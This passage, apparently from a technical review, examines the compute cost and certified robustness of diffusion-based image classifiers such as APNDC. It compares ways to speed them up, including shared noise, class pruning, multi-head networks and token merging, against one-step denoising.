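If T is 1,000 here, the plain classifier takes about a millisecond per evaluation. At that rate, an APNDC certificate would take 2.7 hours with 100 noise levels and 27 hours with 1,000. Certifying 512 images at one smoothing noise level would take one card 58 days with 100 levels and 1.6 years with 1,000. A fair comparison with other methods would require certifying the full test set of 10,000 images with 100,000 copies each, which would take about 31 years even with 100 levels. Many cards can share this work because the noisy copies are independent, but the total computation stays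 the same.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each noisy copy costs a hundred times as much as on CIFAR-10, and the network is slower too. Chen and colleagues give these figures for certifying one 64 × 64 image on an RTX 3090:

| Method | Noisy copies | Time per certificate | Time per noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| APNDC, all classes | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁶ s (35 days) | 3,000 s |
| APNDC, dropping unlikely classes early | 1,000 | 10⁵ s (28 hours) | 100 s |
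| *DensePure* | 10,000 | 3 × 10⁵ s (3.5 days) | 30 s |

They conclude that APNDC with early dropping is more efficient than *DensePure*. That is true of the certificates they computed, but APNDC is more than three times slower per noisy copy. With 10,000 copies, it would need about 12 days per image.

### Using the same noise for every class

A diffusion classifier that draws separate noise for each class can pick the wrong class because that class got an easier noisy image. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving the network the same noisy image for every class at a given noise level. The comparison then depends less on chance, so the classifier needs fewer noise levels, though each evaluation takes as much compute as before.

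The classifier needs only the difference between two labels' errors, e_a and e_b, and the variance of that difference is

Var(e_a − e_b) = Var(e_a) + Var(e_b) − 2 Cov(e_a, e_b)

Separate noise makes the covariance zero. With shared noise, an image that is hard to denoise under one label is usually hard under the other too, so the covariance is large and most of the variance cancels.

The earlier one-dimensional example, with class means of +1 and −1, an input of 0.4 and σ = 1, can show the size of the effect if 100 more numbers are added to the "image". These numbers are all 0 in this input and have the same distribution in both classes (mean 0 and variance 1), so the expected difference in error between the labels is still 0.4. With shared noise, the extra numbers add the same amount to both errors, and the difference has a standard deviation of 1. With separate noise, the standard deviation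 is 5.1. Reducing it to 0.2 by averaging takes 25 draws of shared noise or about 650 draws of separate noise. Sharing would not help without the extra numbers, so the saving comes from the parts of an image that have nothing to do with its class.

With shared noise, Chen and colleagues found that as few as eight noise levels were enough to maintain clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which takes 80 evaluations per prediction, fewer than DiffPure needs. However, the certificates use at least 100 levels, and reducing the number from 1,000 to 100 lowered certified accuracy by up to 3.7 points. The claim of a tenfold reduction in computation "without compromising certified robustness" is therefore slightly too strong.

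Using few noise levels may also make the classifier less robust, even if its clean accuracy holds up. In their earlier paper, Chen and colleagues found that using fewer levels hardly changed clean accuracy but greatly reduced accuracy under attack. They also found no benefit from sharing noise between classes, probably because they were already averaging over all the noise levels. An attack on the eight-level classifier with shared noise would show whether sharing also preserves its robustness.

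Sharing noise between classes predates the certification paper. Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Just Leaf It* as part of Li and colleagues' 2023 method.

### Dropping unlikely classes early

Most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are obviously wrong for any given photograph, so evaluating all of them at every noise level wastes computation. Chen and colleagues use a procedure called sift-and-refine:

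1. At one noise level, compute the denoising error for every remaining class.
2. Find the lowest error, and drop every class whose error exceeds it by more than a fixed threshold.
3. Repeat for a few more noise levels.
4. Discard the errors so far, and compute new totals for the surviving classes over a longer list of noise levels.
5. Return the class with the lowest total.

An easy image loses most of its candidate classes immediately, while an ambiguous one keeps more and takes longer to classify. The threshold applies to the error at a single noise level, so one misleading noise draw can permanently remove the correct class.

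Sift-and-refine cuts the time for an ImageNet certificate from 3 × 10⁶ to 10⁵ seconds, a factor of 30. Including the reduction from 1,000 noise levels to 100 would give a factor of 300. The introduction of the certification paper gives a factor of 1,000, which is not achievable this way. Without any savings, a noisy copy takes 1,000 × 1,000 evaluations, so a factor of 1,000 would leave 1,000 evaluations per copy. The first round of sifting uses all of these, one per class, so the classifier would have to stop after that round. The reported time suggests that it uses about 3,300 evaluations per copy.

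It is also unclear how much this pruning lowers certified accuracy on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues do not report results without pruning, and certifying 512 images without it would take one card almost 50 years.

Pruning classes on a fixed schedule also reduces the number of evaluations. The most accurate of the 16 schedules tested scores all 1,000 classes at two noise levels and keeps the best 500, then keeps 80 after five levels and 40 after fifteen, and chooses among those after fifty. It takes 5,700 evaluations instead of 50,000 and reached 59.18% accuracy on ImageNet. The other 15 reached between 54.10% and 58.20%, and the one with the most evaluations, 8,000, reached only 56.05%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 512 images, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

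A statistical test can replace the fixed threshold or schedule. Deltadahl and colleagues kept drawing noise levels and noise for their blood-cell classifier and dropped a class when a paired t-test showed that its errors were higher than another class's. They allowed between 20 and 2,000 rounds per image and used a strict p-value threshold of 0.002 because the errors do not quite meet the test's assumptions. A strict threshold is also needed because testing after every round gives the correct class many chances to be dropped by mistake. They concede that the amount of computation still grows with the number of classes, but this matters less in medicine, where there are often only about ten.

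Shanbhag and colleagues use relationships between labels instead. Their method arranges ImageNet's classes in a tree and scores broad labels such as "animal" before specific ones such as "hammerhead shark". It discards the worst branches at each level of the tree and runs the usual classifier on the labels that remain. They tested it with Stable Diffusion 2.0:

| Pruning rule | Accuracy | Right label among the top five | Time per class |
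|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.70% | 89.70% | 1,600 s |
| Keep the best half at each level | 64.90% | 86.30% | 980 s |
| Keep labels within two standard deviations of the best | 63.20% | 86.30% | 650 s |

The times cover whole classes of test images, so they show only the relative saving, which is at most a factor of 2.5. Another of their tables lists 980 seconds instead of 650 for the two-standard-deviation rule. On CIFAR-100, one setting saved 34% of the time and raised accuracy from 68.93% to 72.23%, while a more aggressive setting saved 72.5% but lowered accuracy to 56.79%.

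The tree would be hard to use with APNDC. A text-to-image model can score "a photo of an animal", but a model conditioned only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes has no label for "animal". The tree might also create a weakness, since an attacker could try to get the correct branch discarded early. Shanbhag and colleagues did not test the tree under attack.

### Pruning and the certificate

Pruning, like the approximations in APNDC and for the same reason, does not invalidate a smoothing certificate. If pruning removes the correct class for some noisy copies, the certified radius shrinks but remains valid for the pruned classifier.

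Each noisy copy needs its own pruning, though, because the smoothing proof doesn't cover a shortlist of classes made once from the clean image and used for every copy. Sharing a shortlist would take much less computation, but an attacker who changed the image could change the shortlist and, through it, every vote. A small ordinary network could choose the shortlist, as in Li and colleagues' method for uncertified predictions, but it would have to take only the noisy copy as input and would probably need training on noisy images to be useful.

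The Lipschitz certificate for the plain diffusion classifier doesn't easily carry over to a pruned one. It limits how quickly the full scores can change, but a pruned classifier can drop a class because of its error at one noise level. A tiny change to the image could therefore eliminate a class whose full score would still have been the best. A certificate for the pruned classifier would also have to bound the error at every pruning step.

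### Making each evaluation cheaper or more useful

A network that denoises the image for every class at once would need T evaluations instead of T × K. Chen and colleagues built one in their earlier paper by widening the last layer to produce K outputs, a design they call multi-head diffusion.

With ordinary diffusion training, the network generated images as well as the original model did, but it reached only 60% accuracy as a classifier on CIFAR-10. All its outputs share the same internal features, and it had learned features that suited every class, so its predictions for different classes were almost identical. Exaggerating the effect of the label did not help.

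They solved this by training the multi-head network to copy an ordinary diffusion model's output for every class, which reduced the Robust Diffusion Classifier's time from 9.86 to 1.43 seconds. They write that its accuracy and robustness remained intact, but accuracy fell under the L∞ attack, as mentioned earlier, and from 84.76% to 82.03% under the L2 attack. A multi-head network could also serve as the base classifier for smoothing. The certification paper does not use one because that requires training another diffusion model, but on CIFAR-10 it would remove up to nine tenths of the evaluations in every certificate.

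Token compression reduces the work within each evaluation. Many diffusion networks divide an image into a grid of small patches, called tokens, and compare each token with all the others, which is expensive. Merging similar tokens makes image generation faster with little loss of quality, but Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *BiGain*, show that it damages classification much sooner. Their method merges tokens mainly in smooth areas and leaves edges and textures alone. With Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 2,000 ImageNet images, accuracy changed as follows:

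| Tokens merged | Standard merging | *BiGain* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.05% | 57.05% |
| 30% | 52.35% | 55.80% |
| 50% | 47.55% | 52.50% |
| 70% | 37.35% | 44.50% |

The savings are small relative to the lost accuracy. On a dataset of pet breeds, *BiGain*'s merging removed 10% of the arithmetic and lowered accuracy by 2.65 points. Another version, which keeps all the tokens but compares each one with a reduced set, removed 14.2% and lowered accuracy by 1.13 points. Pruning classes saves far more computation. Liu and colleagues did not test robustness, and an APNDC certificate may be sensitive to the lost accuracy, because a large radius requires an almost unanimous vote.

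### Accelerations that did not help

Chen and colleagues also report several failures. In one, they replaced evenly spaced noise levels with Gauss quadrature, a more accurate way to approximate an integral from a few points, but this made no difference to clean accuracy or certified robustness. This suggests that the gaps between noise levels are not the main source of error.

They also tried using the same noise at every noise level as well as for every class, but this did not reduce the variance of the difference between two classes. The one-dimensional example suggests why it could even increase the variance. In that example, a positive ε favours the wrong class at every noise level. With independent draws, the errors partly cancel when the classifier adds them up, but with a single shared draw, they all favour the same class.

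Faster generators have not helped either. Consistency models can generate an image in one or a few steps, and in their earlier paper Chen and colleagues hoped that such models would reduce the number of noise levels. In the certification paper, they observe that consistency models determine the class of an image at high noise and only refine details at low noise. At low noise, the outputs for different classes are therefore too similar to tell apart, and at high noise the input has lost too much information. They give no accuracy figures, but the poor results for MeanFlow, another fast generator, are consistent with this.

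### Accuracy gained for the extra computation

One-step denoising followed by an ordinary classifier is the obvious alternative for certification. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, APNDC with 100 noise levels has a certified accuracy 3.3 percentage points higher than the fine-tuned version of Carlini and colleagues' method, but it needs about 100 times as many diffusion evaluations. Using 1,000 levels adds another 1.9 points and takes ten times as many evaluations as using 100. At radius 1.0, APNDC with 100 levels has no advantage. If the separate classifier counts as an extra evaluation, APNDC with 100 levels still needs about 50 times as many evaluations as the one-step method.

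The gain is larger when the alternative uses a weaker classifier. APNDC's lead at radius 0.5 was 11 points when an ordinary convolutional network replaced the large pretrained one. Someone with a good class-conditional diffusion model, no extra data and a lot of computing power might prefer APNDC. One-step denoising seems much better for anyone with access to a strong pretrained classifier.

Chen and colleagues do not report a comparison at equal compute, but it would probably favour one-step denoising even more, because the method could use the extra compute for a far larger classifier or for several classifiers voting together. More noisy copies would hardly help. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires 97.9% of the votes with 100,000 copies and 97.7% with an unlimited number.

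On ImageNet, APNDC with pruning uses roughly 300 times as many diffusion evaluations as one-step denoising with 10,000 copies. Its certified accuracy is at least 6.8 points higher than that of the baselines it was compared with, but those baselines are weak.

For uncertified predictions, the natural alternative is an adversarially trained network, which takes 0.01 seconds. The fast version of the Robust Diffusion Classifier takes about 140 times as long. It may be more accurate against L∞ attacks, but it is slightly less accurate against L2 attacks. It has a clear advantage only against attacks that the network was not trained to resist.

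### Moving the cost into training

Researchers have recently tried to keep some of the benefit of diffusion models without running them hundreds of times per prediction. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) add noise to an image once, pass it through a frozen diffusion network, and give the network's internal features to a small trained classifier, called a head. A prediction takes one pass through the network regardless of the number of classes, and the head needs no adversarial training.

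The tested heads use either a single linear layer or an attention layer, which can weigh features against one another. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for features from the same block of the network. PGD is a standard gradient attack, and APGD is a stronger variant used in AutoAttack. The step sets how much noise the method adds.

| Head | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
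| Linear, step 10 | 81% | 60.64% | 59.55% | 4% |
| Linear, step 30 | 77% | 49.19% | 40.93% | 5% |
| Attention, step 50 | 81% | 34.05% | 33.40% | 46% |
| Attention, step 90 | 73% | 39.43% | 44.38% | 56% |
| Ordinary vision transformer | 97.88% | 0.27% | 0% | 0% |

An image should count as correct under AutoAttack only if every attack in the set fails, so accuracy under AutoAttack should not be higher than under APGD. For the attention heads, it is about 12 points higher, which suggests that random noise disrupted the attacks. The robust accuracy of the step-90 head is therefore at most 39.43%, and probably lower. The linear heads fail almost completely under AutoAttack.

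*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* supports this reading, reporting that the heads' robustness depends heavily on randomness at prediction time and drops substantially when the attacker averages over that randomness. On ImageNet, Yagoda and colleagues report 61.9% clean accuracy and 46.3% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack for a linear head, but a stronger attack could lower the robust accuracy here too.

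These heads have no certificates, although randomized smoothing would suit them because they already learn from images at one fixed noise level. A certificate with 100,000 copies would take 100,000 diffusion evaluations, as many as one-step denoising. The heads might be too inaccurate to make this worthwhile. With the usual noise schedule, step 90 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.15, where the attention head labels 73% of images correctly. APNDC certifies 82.2% of images at radius 0.25, even though it uses heavier noise.

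*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* uses the diffusion model only during training. In adversarial training, a classifier processes an attacked image while a frozen diffusion network processes a noisy version of the original. A small extra network maps the classifier's features into the diffusion network's format, and the training loss falls as the two sets of features become more similar. Only the ordinary classifier is kept after training, so prediction takes no more compute than before.

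The paper reports consistent gains in both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It combines the method with training on images generated by diffusion models, up to 50 million for CIFAR-10. Total computation is therefore still large, but the developer does it once, during training, instead of at every prediction. The evaluation uses AutoAttack and provides no certificates.

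Among the recent methods that put more work into training, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* provides certificates. It keeps the one-step procedure, so each noisy copy still needs only one pass through the denoiser and one through the classifier.
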